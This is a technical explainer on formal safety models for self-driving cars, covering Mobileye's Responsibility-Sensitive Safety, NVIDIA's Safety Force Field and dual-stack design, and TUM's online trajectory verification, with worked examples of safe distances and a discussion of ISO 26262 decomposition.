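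RSS was motivated partly by the amount of driving needed to show safety statistically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they think society will want machines to be a thousand times better. Showing that on the road would take at least a billion hours, or about thirty billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. A proof about the rules of driving doesn't need those miles, but it covers only nominal safety, meaning the car's decisions when its hardware and software work.

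### The safe following distance

In the simplest case, one car follows another along a single lane and must be able to stop if the leader brakes hard. The calculation needs six quantities:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that response time
- b_min, the braking the rear car is sure to achieve
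- b_max, the hardest braking it expects from the front car

In the worst case, the rear car happens to be accelerating when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min, and stopping from that speed takes another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). The front car meanwhile travels v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The gap must at least equal the difference between the two cars' distances:

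d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

If the front car is so much faster that the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a of 3 m/s², b_min of 4 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before it reacts and 57.8 m while braking from 21.5 m/s. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore about 43 m, close to the two-second gap that many drivers learn. Changing one value at a time gives:

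| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 63 m |
| Rear car sure of 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car sure of only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 101 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68 m |

The last row is the most cautious assumption possible about the car ahead, that it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because normal traffic could not flow if every driver assumed this. They see the choice of parameters as a trade-off between caution and usefulness, and want regulators to make it.

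For two cars heading towards each other, the formula adds the two stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. With the same values, each car needs 68 m to stop, so the safe distance is 136 m. RSS also has a separate braking value for each car, so it can require a car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than the one in its proper lane.

### Sideways movement, junctions and hidden traffic

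Oncoming cars on a country road safely come much closer than 136 m to each other because each stays in its lane. RSS therefore treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

The sideways rule follows the same pattern. If both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake to zero sideways speed, a small margin μ must still remain between them. Suppose they accelerate sideways at 0.2 m/s² and brake sideways at 0.8 m/s². Two cars driving exactly parallel then need a gap of 6 cm plus μ. If one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 53 cm plus μ.

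A car's "proper response" to a dangerous situation depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that has got too close to the one ahead must brake at a rate of at least b_min once the response time is over, while a car that has moved too close to one beside it must stop moving sideways towards it. Suppose the learned planner on the country road starts to steer the car across the centre line with an oncoming car 100 m away. The lengthwise distance was already too short, so the danger begins when the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, and the proper response is to stop moving sideways. A checker that could only brake might leave the car straddling the line.

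At junctions where one route has priority over another, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the priority route. As long as it can, the car with priority may drive on normally. A green light gives a route priority but does not entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction, which Mobileye sums up as "right of way is given, not taken". RSS therefore covers some hazards that a plain collision check misses, such as running a red light. But a D(D) checker that applies these rules also needs ASIL D information about lanes, priorities and lights.

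RSS requires a car to assume that any spot it can't see may contain a road user, unless that road user would have to be behaving unreasonably. A car edging out past a building may assume that cross traffic stays below some speed limit, but it must edge out slowly enough to be safe from traffic at speeds up to that limit. Without such a limit, it could never pull out. A car passing a parked van may assume that a child hidden behind the van will not run into the road.

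Finally, if someone else misbehaves and the car can still avoid a crash by doing more than its basic response, it must take evasive action, as long as this does not break its obligations to anyone else. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, explains that the car may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It may not cause another crash to do so, even one that looks milder, because the other vehicle might have a baby in the back seat.

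### Why no collision follows if everyone complies

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes each rule as a pair: a condition the car can check from present positions and speeds, and a proper response that is safe to carry out whenever the condition holds. The car only has to keep a safe response available, without predicting what other road users will actually do.

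The proof is by induction over time. A car starts driving only when the situation is safe. If the situation always stays safe, there is no collision. Otherwise, at some moment a distance becomes too short. Just before that moment the distance was still safe, so by definition starting the proper response now avoids a crash. The car continues the response until the situation is safe again or, if it is following another car, until it has stopped. It may not drive off again while the danger lasts. The next stretch of driving therefore also begins in a safe situation, and the argument repeats.

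RSS works in heavy traffic because the car can calculate limits for each nearby vehicle separately and then apply the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules with this in mind. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The RSS paper concludes that no collisions occur if all road users comply with RSS. A single compliant car among human drivers gets a weaker guarantee. When following another car, for instance, it will not hit the car ahead as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves that no collisions occur in a formal model of RSS, and adds monitors that detect during a drive whether the proof applies to the current situation.

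### Ice, brakes and other unknowns

The formulas take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, and the proof does not cover how often perception gets them wrong. Mobileye addresses that risk separately, through redundant sensing.

Even with perfect perception, the car has to know how hard it and the car ahead can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what that involves in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known critics of the self-driving industry's safety claims, but the paper was not a hostile review. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, paid for the research and employed Jack Weast.

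Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumed. A rear car with better brakes can hit the front car partway through the manoeuvre even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If b_min is 8 m/s² and b_max is 4 m/s² in the worked example, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by about 2.4 m before it slows to the front car's speed. The error is small here and easy to correct, and they propose an extra term for such cases.

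The physical world is a harder problem because braking depends on tyres, brake temperature, slope, camber and bends. Bends matter because a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left to slow it. Even on the same stretch of road, the lead car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some probably can, so no value of b_max is certain.

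Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s across a range of braking abilities and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. About 40 m is enough if both cars have good brakes on a good surface, but the follower needs about 695 m if it is on ice and the leader is not. A car that always kept the worst-case distance would be unacceptable to its users on a dry summer day.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues build their remedy on this idea, dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice patches", each with firm limits on braking. The RSS proof holds within each region. The car estimates which region it is in and drives more cautiously when it has reason to, for example by slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

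This is sensible, but it makes the car's safety depend on the estimate. If the estimate is dry tarmac but the road is icy, a car that keeps a distance of 40 m has no guarantee of safety. A development team would need statistical evidence of how often the estimate is wrong, and RSS was meant to make that kind of evidence unnecessary for planning.

### What IEEE 2846 took over

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took over the question of which values a car may assume. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a slide deck on the planned standard, treats such assumptions as central to safe driving and gives the maximum braking of a leading car as an example. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. IEEE (2022) announced in June that it had published the standard, IEEE 2846, and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had become acting chair.

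The standard adopted the assumptions behind RSS but does not require RSS itself. According to IEEE, it defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in their safety models. An IEEE white paper applies the same assumptions to several models. A companion document, IEEE (2024), gives methods for choosing values and validating the choice. Two developers can therefore both consider a leading car's maximum braking but choose different values for it and keep different distances. IEEE notes that following the companion document does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. IEEE approved an amendment to the main standard in 2025.

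### Never at fault, or never in a crash?

A car can have perfect sensors, follow RSS and still crash. Suppose it is behind a van on a motorway, and the van hides a broken-down car in the lane ahead. At the last moment the van swerves away. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers commonly leave much less. They therefore base the following distance on the assumption that the van is keeping its own safe distance. If that assumption is wrong and the follower has no room to swerve, it hits the stationary car but is not responsible under their definitions. A car with a green light is also not responsible if it hits a pedestrian who steps out too late for it to stop.

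ISO 26262 defines harm as injury, regardless of who is to blame. A team that uses RSS as its checker's specification has a clear requirement to verify, but it still has to find out how often people get hurt in crashes where its vehicle followed the RSS rules.

Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, argues more broadly against judging self-driving cars by fault alone. He imagines a robotaxi that brakes more sharply than people expect, so human drivers keep running into it. It might never be at fault and still crash twice as often as a human driver. RSS does little to prevent this, because its following-distance rule allows needless braking no harder than b_max and places responsibility on the car behind. RSS alone therefore cannot be the checker's requirement for the goal against braking without cause.

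Koopman also doubts that anyone can assign blame reliably. Courts take years, and the company that holds the data has a strong incentive to blame someone else. He cites a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company put most of the fault on the other driver, but that did not make the turn safe.

Counting every crash also has problems, particularly in simulation. *AETHER* (2026) tested four learned planners in reconstructed scenes, first with other traffic replaying its recorded movements and then with traffic that reacted. With reacting traffic, collisions in which the planner was not at fault fell by 0.28 per run, while at-fault collisions did not change significantly. Many of the not-at-fault collisions therefore happened because the replayed traffic could not brake. Nearly all the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions,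 and in only 6% had the planner's car braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before. These planners therefore did not behave like Koopman's sharp-braking robotaxi, although other planners could.

Critics made the point about blame soon after RSS appeared. Shashua replied in November 2017 that RSS was not meant to shield manufacturers from liability, since human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that RSS does not let a car cause a collision even when the car has the right of way. He also reported that Mobileye had gone through 37 crash scenarios from the US road safety agency NHTSA, covering 99.4% of some six million crashes, and had found none in which RSS assigned blame differently from common sense. That supports RSS as a definition of fault, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes a car following RSS would have avoided.

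Mobileye's more recent position covers both the accidents its cars cause and the system's overall failure rate. On an undated page about its methods, Mobileye sets a target of zero failures for driving decisions. This is attainable only because a failure there means an accident that the car itself causes. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the system as a whole to fail no more often than human drivers do, and calls for the company to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Using both measures is close to Koopman's proposal to report both total crashes and at-fault crashes.

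### Filtering a learned planner

RSS does not depend on how a planner reaches its decisions, so engineers can put it behind a neural network as a filter. Several times a second, the filter takes the list of nearby road users and calculates the safe distances to each. For each one that is dangerously close, it works out the permitted acceleration and sideways movement, and then it applies the strictest limits. The filter passes the planner's command if it lies within these limits and otherwise substitutes a permitted one. In the worked example, if the gap shrinks to 40 m and the planner still commands gentle acceleration, the filter can allow this for half a second, after which the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again.

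Some researchers use RSS in training instead. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) includes it in the reward for a reinforcement learning planner. This may well make the planner drive better, but nothing enforces the RSS rules once it is on the road, so training with RSS does not provide the redundant element that ASIL decomposition requires.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured how a filter of this kind affects a strong end-to-end network, TransFuser v6. They left the network's training unchanged and added a guard that adjusts throttle, brake and steering just before the command reaches the car. One of the guard's five rules uses an RSS-style following distance. The others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. The distance rule leaves out acceleration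 during the response time, so with the values of the worked example it would require 35 m instead of 43 m. The guard partly compensates for this by blocking the throttle when an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

They tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on 100 short routes with rare hazards and unfamiliar objects, three times each.

| Unfamiliar scenes | Without guard | With guard |
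|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes on which the car was penalised for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved two kinds of collision, but it also slowed driving and caused more routes to run out of time. On familiar versions of the same routes, it did slightly more harm than good, with clean completions falling from 93.3% to 92.3%. These comparisons are somewhat rough because the figures for the unguarded network come from a public leaderboard, not a parallel run. They also do not separate the effect of the RSS rule from that of the other four rules.

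The guard would not be independent enough to serve as one half of an ASIL D split, because it reads object detections and a map of the scene from the same network that drives the car. Radar helps, since it can detect a solid object that the network doesn't recognise, and in one test the guard stopped the car from driving into a painted wall that the network treated as open road. But the guard looks for obstacles only in a corridor around the network's planned path. When that path bends around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor and relies on the network to get past. A wrong path can therefore cause the planner and the guard to fail together.

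The guard also does not plan a path of its own. In one scene, the network steered towards the oncoming lane. The guard found no acceptable command and stopped the car, and the simulator recorded a timeout. On a real country road, the car could stop in front of oncoming traffic.

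## NVIDIA: a behaviour planner paired with separate collision avoidance

NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers and holds a patent on splitting an ASIL D goal within such software. The patent, *Safety decomposition architecture for autonomous machine applications* (Ng, Pullaikudi Veedu and colleagues, 2025), describes a behaviour planner paired with a separate collision-avoidance function. NVIDIA applied for the patent, US 12,202,518, in October 2021 and received it in January 2025.

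The behaviour planner is the primary component, and the collision-avoidance function monitors safety. Each must be able to prevent a violation of the safety goals without the other, so the planner has to meet those goals as well as drive. The car violates a goal only if both fail at the same time. As specified, the design therefore satisfies ISO 26262's first condition for a split.

The patent's abstract doesn't assign an ASIL to either part. It describes using two or more safety assessments to satisfy a higher level, such as ASIL D. That best fits B(D) + B(D) or C(D) + A(D), because in a D(D) + QM(D) split one part would already have the higher level. Either pair would be awkward for a learned planner, which has no accepted way to reach an ASIL of its own, so a team using a learned planner would probably have to choose D(D) + QM(D).

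The inventors argue that the two components are independent because they work in different ways, so a design error in one should not recur in the other. This diversity is a reasonable start, but the claim that two independent failures must coincide assumes the independence that a dependent failure analysis has to establish. The failures also needn't start at the same time. Collision avoidance rarely intervenes, so it could be broken for weeks before the planner makes a dangerous mistake. The car would need regular self-tests to detect the fault.

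Three of the eight inventors had already published a collision-avoidance method, Safety Force Field, so it is the obvious candidate for the second component.

### Braking before it is too late

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that every road user has a "safety procedure" and should apply it before it is too late. For a car driving straight ahead, the procedure is to brake firmly until it stops. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its procedure brakes at 4 m/s², the same values as in the RSS example. It needs 50 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 50 m from the wall. Before that point, Safety Force Field does not restrict the planner.

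Moving traffic makes a second braking rate necessary, because a car may brake harder than its procedure requires. If the limit is 8 m/s², the front of the car will be somewhere between these two positions:

| Time from now | Distance at hardest braking | Distance under the safety procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 m | 18 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 25 m (stopped) | 42 m |
| 5 s | 25 m | 50 m (stopped) |

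The car's "claimed set" is everything between the two columns, extended backwards by the length of the car. The set covers both space and time, so two cars' sets can include the same patch of road at different times without overlapping. A wall's claimed set is its own position for all time. When two claimed sets overlap, both road users must apply their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

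If two of these cars approach each other head-on, their claimed sets touch at a gap of 100 m, the sum of the two stopping distances, and both must brake. If one follows the other, the sets touch at 25 m, because the follower needs up to 50 m to stop and the leader might need only 25 m. Only the follower has to brake, since braking by the leader would close the gap faster.

RSS requires 136 m and 43 m in the same two cases. The whole difference comes from the half-second response time, during which RSS also allows for acceleration. Nistér and colleagues leave response time out of the basic rule and expect each developer to add a margin for its own system's delay. Adding half a second of travel at constant speed increases their distances to 120 m and 35 m.

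The overlap test covers every moment, so it can also detect collisions partway through braking, which Koopman and colleagues found the original RSS formula could miss.

### Deciding which actions are good enough

To compare an action with the safety procedure, the software needs a measure of how bad an overlap is, which Nistér and colleagues call the safety potential. It is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. One version adds up how long each car would still have been moving after the first contact.

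Suppose the two oncoming cars are only 90 m apart when they start to brake at 4 m/s². They collide after 3.4 s, each still travelling at about 6 m/s. Each would have needed another 1.6 s to stop, so the safety potential is 3.2 s.

If P is the safety potential and x₁ and x₂ describe the position and motion of the two cars, the chain rule gives its rate of change:

dP/dt = (∂P/∂x₁)·(dx₁/dt) + (∂P/∂x₂)·(dx₂/dt)

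The first term depends on the first car's action and the second on the other car's, so neither car has to predict what the other will do. Each car must make its own term at least as low as the safety procedure would. The procedure keeps that term at or below zero, because a car's claimed set doesn't grow while the car follows its procedure. If both cars comply, P cannot rise, so if it starts at zero it stays there, the claimed sets never overlap and the cars never touch.

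With steering, the safety procedure also has to reduce sideways movement, for example by continuing straight ahead or lining the car up with its lane. A pedestrian who may not have noticed the car gets a different procedure, which can be loose enough to allow running in any direction at full speed. Hidden road users get much the same treatment as in RSS.

For each conflict, the software tests combinations of steering and acceleration and marks as acceptable those that are at least as good as the safety procedure. Ng explains in *DRIVE Labs* that the software then chooses the acceptable combination that changes the planner's command least. For example, if the planner cuts in too closely ahead of another car, the software can reject the steering but allow the acceleration, because speeding up opens the gap. The safety procedure is always acceptable, so the software always has at least one option,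 however many vehicles surround the car.

### Mobileye's complaint

Much of this resembles RSS, and Mobileye objected within days of NVIDIA's announcement. In *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), Mobileye accused NVIDIA of copying RSS and renaming its parts, with "proper response" becoming "safety procedure". Mobileye also said NVIDIA had approached it about working together in 2018 and then backed out. Nistér and colleagues cite a 2017 NVIDIA document on Safety Force Field, and Mobileye published RSS the same year, so it is hard to tell from outside which came first.

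Safety Force Field does resemble RSS, but Mobileye overstated the resemblance when it claimed that Safety Force Field contains all five of RSS's common-sense rules. One of those rules requires a car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Nistér and colleagues do not rely on evasive manoeuvres beyond the safety procedure, because such manoeuvres carry no guarantee and could endanger someone else. They also treat lengthwise and sideways movement together, whereas RSS calculates a separate distance for each. A car edging diagonally into a queue is not clear of its neighbour in either direction, so they argue that only a joint calculation can show that the move is safe.

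Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* that the main safety concepts fit into one mathematical framework, reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach or be kept out of. Engineers can then compare such models by their assumptions about other road users, which is more useful than comparing their vocabulary.

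Mobileye also objected that NVIDIA had not specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye thought too simple for useful driving. This objection matters more for an ASIL D split, because nobody can verify a checker without knowing exactly what it should do. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow*, part of the manual for a test-and-development release, gives some of the missing detail. By default, each road user brakes while holding its steering constant. A developer can instead make the claimed sets go straight or follow the road, and can widen them to allow for reaction time and imprecise control.

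### What the proof needs from the rest of the car

According to Ng, no collisions can occur if all road users comply, nobody brakes harder than the assumed maximum, and perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins. For a single compliant car among ordinary drivers, the guarantee is only that it does not itself create or worsen a dangerous situation.

The condition on perception is the hardest to meet. Nistér and colleagues deal with imprecise measurements by taking the worst value within a confidence interval, such as the shortest plausible distance to an obstacle. That doesn't help if the perception software misses the obstacle. For this case, they propose calculating the constraints separately for three or more redundant perception systems and allowing the actions that a majority would allow. With three systems, the vote can correct for one that misses the obstacle but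 not two, so it works only if the systems don't share a weakness such as poor detection in low sun.

The test release takes a list of obstacles within 120 m, the car's own speed and steering angle, and a map of nearby lanes. The 120 m limit can be too short for a fast country road. Two cars approaching each other at 25 m/s (90 km/h) each and braking at 4 m/s² need 156 m between them to stop, even if both brake immediately. A developer would have to extend the range, lower the speed or assume harder braking. The margin for reaction time is also off by default, so a developer has to turn it on or allow for the delay elsewhere.

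Collision avoidance also depends on the lane map, because at speed the claimed sets have to follow the road. If they ran straight ahead on a bend, the sets of two cars approaching each other could cross even though both cars were keeping to their lanes, and the software would brake for no reason. Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that cars usually have less redundancy for perceiving paths than for perceiving obstacles. If the planner and the collision avoidance use the same wrong lane map, the planner may steer the car out of its lane while the collision avoidance still treats the car as staying in it.

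NVIDIA's engineers have worked on splitting both of these inputs. *Combining Rule-Based and Learned Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Systems and Applications* (Cox, Ehsanibenafati and colleagues, 2022) describes running rule-based and learned methods in parallel, partly because the rule-based method makes decomposition easier. *Safety Decomposition for Path Determination in Autonomous Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ehsanibenafati and colleagues, 2022) describes deriving lanes and paths from several sources of data. Both are patent applications, so they don't establish that any car uses these designs, but they suggest that NVIDIA thought splitting the planning software was not enough without a similar split in perception.

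Charles Vorbach, another of the patent's inventors, had tested Safety Force Field as an intern at NVIDIA. *Safety Forcefield Verification* notes that the proof rests on assumptions and that someone still had to measure how robust the software was and how often it intervened needlessly. Vorbach built a simulation in which the car brakes a set time after the software detects a conflict, then repeats the manoeuvre from an earlier point. Comparing the two runs shows how much margin the software needs to avoid both missed and false alarms. Vorbach hoped this might lay some of the groundwork for ASIL certification, so the module evidently had not yet been certified.

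### A car in the wrong lane

Safety Force Field can permit the malfunction in the country-road example. If the planner moves the car fully into the oncoming lane while another car is 150 m away, and both are travelling at 20 m/s, each car's claimed set covers the next 50 m. The sets don't overlap, so the software doesn't intervene.

The software intervenes at 100 m, when both cars must brake. If both do, they stop just short of each other. If the other driver is looking at a phone, only the automated car brakes, and the cars collide about three seconds later at a combined speed of roughly 100 km/h. The software also allows steering back into the correct lane, but braking in the wrong lane is enough.

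The proof still holds in this crash because the other driver broke the rule, but the crash violates the safety goal. A checker that takes over the D rating must by itself keep the car from steering into oncoming traffic, and this one needed the oncoming driver to do half the braking. The basic collision rule is therefore too weak for this goal, even though the goal sounds like a matter of collision avoidance.

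Nistér and colleagues did not intend the method to cover all of safe driving. They put right of way in a separate layer and point out that a car can enter a junction, stop there and still comply with the method, which always allows standing still. They argue, rightly, that a last line of defence against collisions should not depend on reading a traffic light correctly or on knowing that one country bans a turn that another permits. Mobileye, by contrast, included priority rules in RSS.

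*Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Vorbach, 2022), an MIT thesis, addresses what such a collision checker leaves out. It adds supervisors that run in parallel, with separate modules to verify collision avoidance, obedience to traffic rules and lane discipline. Vorbach uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a form of the analysis that Leung and colleagues favour. This method uses the equations of motion to calculate the states from which the car can still stay safe, and a supervisor can then keep the car within them. Vorbach proves the approach safe in theory and implements control methods in DriveWorks, NVIDIA's software kit for automated driving.

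A lane-discipline module would stop the car from crossing the centre line, or at least require a good reason to cross, however far away the oncoming car was. A traffic-rule module would do the same at a red light. But each module backs up the planner on only one kind of requirement. If the planner is QM(D), each module and its inputs must reach ASIL D wherever the goal the module protects is rated D. As modules are added, the verifiable half of the split becomes more like a second driving system.

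### Two stacks in a Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA describes its production software, DRIVE AV, as an end-to-end learned network that does the core driving, paired with a "classical safety stack" that runs in parallel and adds guardrails. This stack is broader than a collision check. The software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it offers address-to-address driver assistance. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, adds that the pairing provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Neither description mentions the patent or Safety Force Field, so we can't assume that the CLA uses the patented split.

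The only ASIL that Kani mentions is for the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, which conforms to ASIL D. That helps with freedom from interference between programs, but the rating doesn't cover the network or the classical stack. Kani also reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, which is not the same as approving an ASIL split.

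"Redundancy in sensing" could mean two sets of sensors, or two programs that interpret the same camera images and share the cameras' blind spots. Kani says that the car's platform has diverse sensors and redundant hardware, but doesn't say which stack uses which sensor. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a trade-press account of a demonstration drive, reports that both stacks run on a single Orin chip. If that is also true of the cars on sale, a fault that stops the chip would stop both stacks, and the driver would have to take over.

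### The component that chooses

A separate component decides which of the two complete stacks drives, and NVIDIA's representatives have described it in different ways. At the demonstration, Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice-president, said that the car takes the safest and most comfortable path, usually the network's. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns to the simpler stack when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). In the latest description, at a conference in September, product director Matt Cragun presented an "arbitration layer" that evaluates both stacks' trajectories in real time and selects one, as Nikkei Business reported in *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

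These could all be the same component, but it matters how that component weighs safety against comfort. Suppose the network proposes overtaking a tractor and the classical stack proposes staying behind it. An arbiter that rejects every unsafe trajectory before considering comfort works as a checker. One that adds safety and comfort into a single score might accept a somewhat riskier manoeuvre because it is smoother.

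The network's own confidence is also a weak basis for the choice. A network trained on few examples of fast motorcycles may still output high confidence that there is time to overtake. The arbiter would need independent evidence that the road is clear.

The arbiter switches between channels, so a split generally doesn't lower its rating. If either stack can cause an ASIL D hazard, the arbiter and any perception it relies on must be ASIL D. Kani and Cragun give no rating for the arbiter. NVIDIA may have developed it to ASIL D, but outsiders can't check this from the company's public descriptions.

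The learned half is also changing quickly. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving models, reasons through a situation in steps before it outputs a trajectory. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, and engineers compress it to about 2 billion for use in a car. Compression can change the model's mistakes, so they would have to repeat any measurement of its error rate on the compressed version. An arbiter that treats the model's trajectories as untrusted could stay the same through such updates, which is one of the better arguments for this kind of design.

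### What the driver and the crash-test award contribute

The CLA's system is at automation level 2, so a human driver supervises it and remains responsible. The driver can control some malfunctions, so the CLA may need an ASIL D argument for fewer goals than a robotaxi does. However, a safe driving record for the CLA would reflect corrections by both the driver and the software.

Kani presents the CLA's Euro NCAP result as recognition of the dual-stack approach. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessor, gave the CLA the highest overall score of the 49 models it tested in 2025. According to Mercedes-Benz's *All-new electric CLA is the safest car tested in 2025* (2026), the score covers protection of adults, children and vulnerable road users, as well as safety assistants. These assistants include automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The result is good evidence that the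 car protects its occupants and that the assistants work in Euro NCAP's tests. Evidence for splitting the safety goal would have to come from a different kind of test, in which engineers feed the car dangerous trajectories from the network and count how many the other components stop.

NVIDIA's own evaluation framework, part of a safety programme called Halos, comes closer. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give illustrative requirements with numerical targets:

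| Requirement | Automation level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking for non-existent obstacles at high speed | 2 | At most one failure in 10,000 hours |
| No collisions that may cause serious injury when crossing junctions without protected priority | 2++ (advanced level 2) | At most one conflict that people could not generally control in 20,000 hours |
| No camera errors about obstacles that affect lane changes | 4 | At most one failure in 10,000 hours |

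Needless braking, the hazard that a cautious checker tends to create, therefore has its own limit. Topan and colleagues calculate that to show with 95% confidence that the junction target holds, a team needs about three times 20,000 hours without a failure, or 60,000 hours. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day could collect that in 75 days. The same fleet would need about a century to test the overall goal of no more than one fatality in ten million hours. NVIDIA therefore relies heavily on simulation, which it checks against recorded drives.

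The junction and braking targets apply to the vehicle as a whole. A team could meet them with an excellent network and a nearly useless safety stack, or the reverse. To support an ASIL split, the team would also need to know how often each stack fails and how often both fail in the same scene.

That evidence becomes more important when no human supervises the car. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes the same pairing of end-to-end and classical stacks in a car meant for level 4 robotaxi services, where the system must operate without a driver. Topan and colleagues report that TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's level 4 system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The assessment covered the safety management plans and verification strategy, which come before any measurement of how independently the two stacks fail.

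## Technical University of Munich: checking every trajectory before it is driven

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have developed a simpler arrangement than NVIDIA's two parallel stacks. Any planner may propose a trajectory, and a checker between the planner and the car's controls verifies it before the car drives it. Engineers call this online verification because the checking happens during the drive rather than once before the car goes on sale. The arrangement is the clearest example of an uncertified planner, QM(D), under a D(D) checker.

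Christian Pek developed the method as a doctoral student at TUM and BMW, and gives a full account of it in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020). He and three colleagues also published it that year in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. The method aims for what Pek calls legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the law. RSS has much the same aim but applies formulas for safe distances, whereas Pek's checker works out where other road users could be.

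### Every legal movement of other road users

A planner usually works with the most likely movement of each vehicle around it, whereas Pek's checker calculates every place that each road user could legally reach. It starts from the measured position and speed, allows for measurement error, and assumes that the road user can speed up, slow down or turn within fixed limits. The simplified model also permits some movements that no real car could make, so the calculated area is larger than the area a car could legally reach. This errs on the safe side, because a trajectory that avoids the larger area also avoids the smaller area within it.

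Left at that, the predicted areas would soon cover the whole road. Pek therefore removes movements that break certain rules, most of them from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted:

- Vehicles do not reverse along a lane, leave the road or change into a lane that runs the other way.
- They exceed the speed limit by no more than a set factor.
- A vehicle behind the car, or merging in front of it, keeps a safe distance.
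- A driver whom the car is overtaking does not endanger it, for instance by accelerating.
- Pedestrians may use a strip along the edge of the road, and those who cross do so at roughly a right angle.

The top walking speed comes from an ISO standard for factory workers near machinery, since nobody has written one for this purpose.

Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s², and will not exceed 25 m/s. It will have travelled between 16 m and 23 m after one second, between 25 m and 73 m after three seconds, and between 25 m and 123 m after five. A planner typically looks about ten seconds ahead, and by then the predicted areas cover so much road that hardly any trajectory could avoid them all.

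### A way to stop, always in reserve

The checker therefore verifies only the first part of each trajectory and adds an emergency manoeuvre of its own, which Pek calls a fail-safe trajectory. In each planning cycle it goes through these steps:

1. Predict the areas that other road users could legally occupy.
2. Work out the states in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe area or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
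3. Find the last moment on the planner's trajectory at which the car can still be sure of reaching such a state.
4. From that moment, calculate a braking or swerving manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted areas and ends in such a state.
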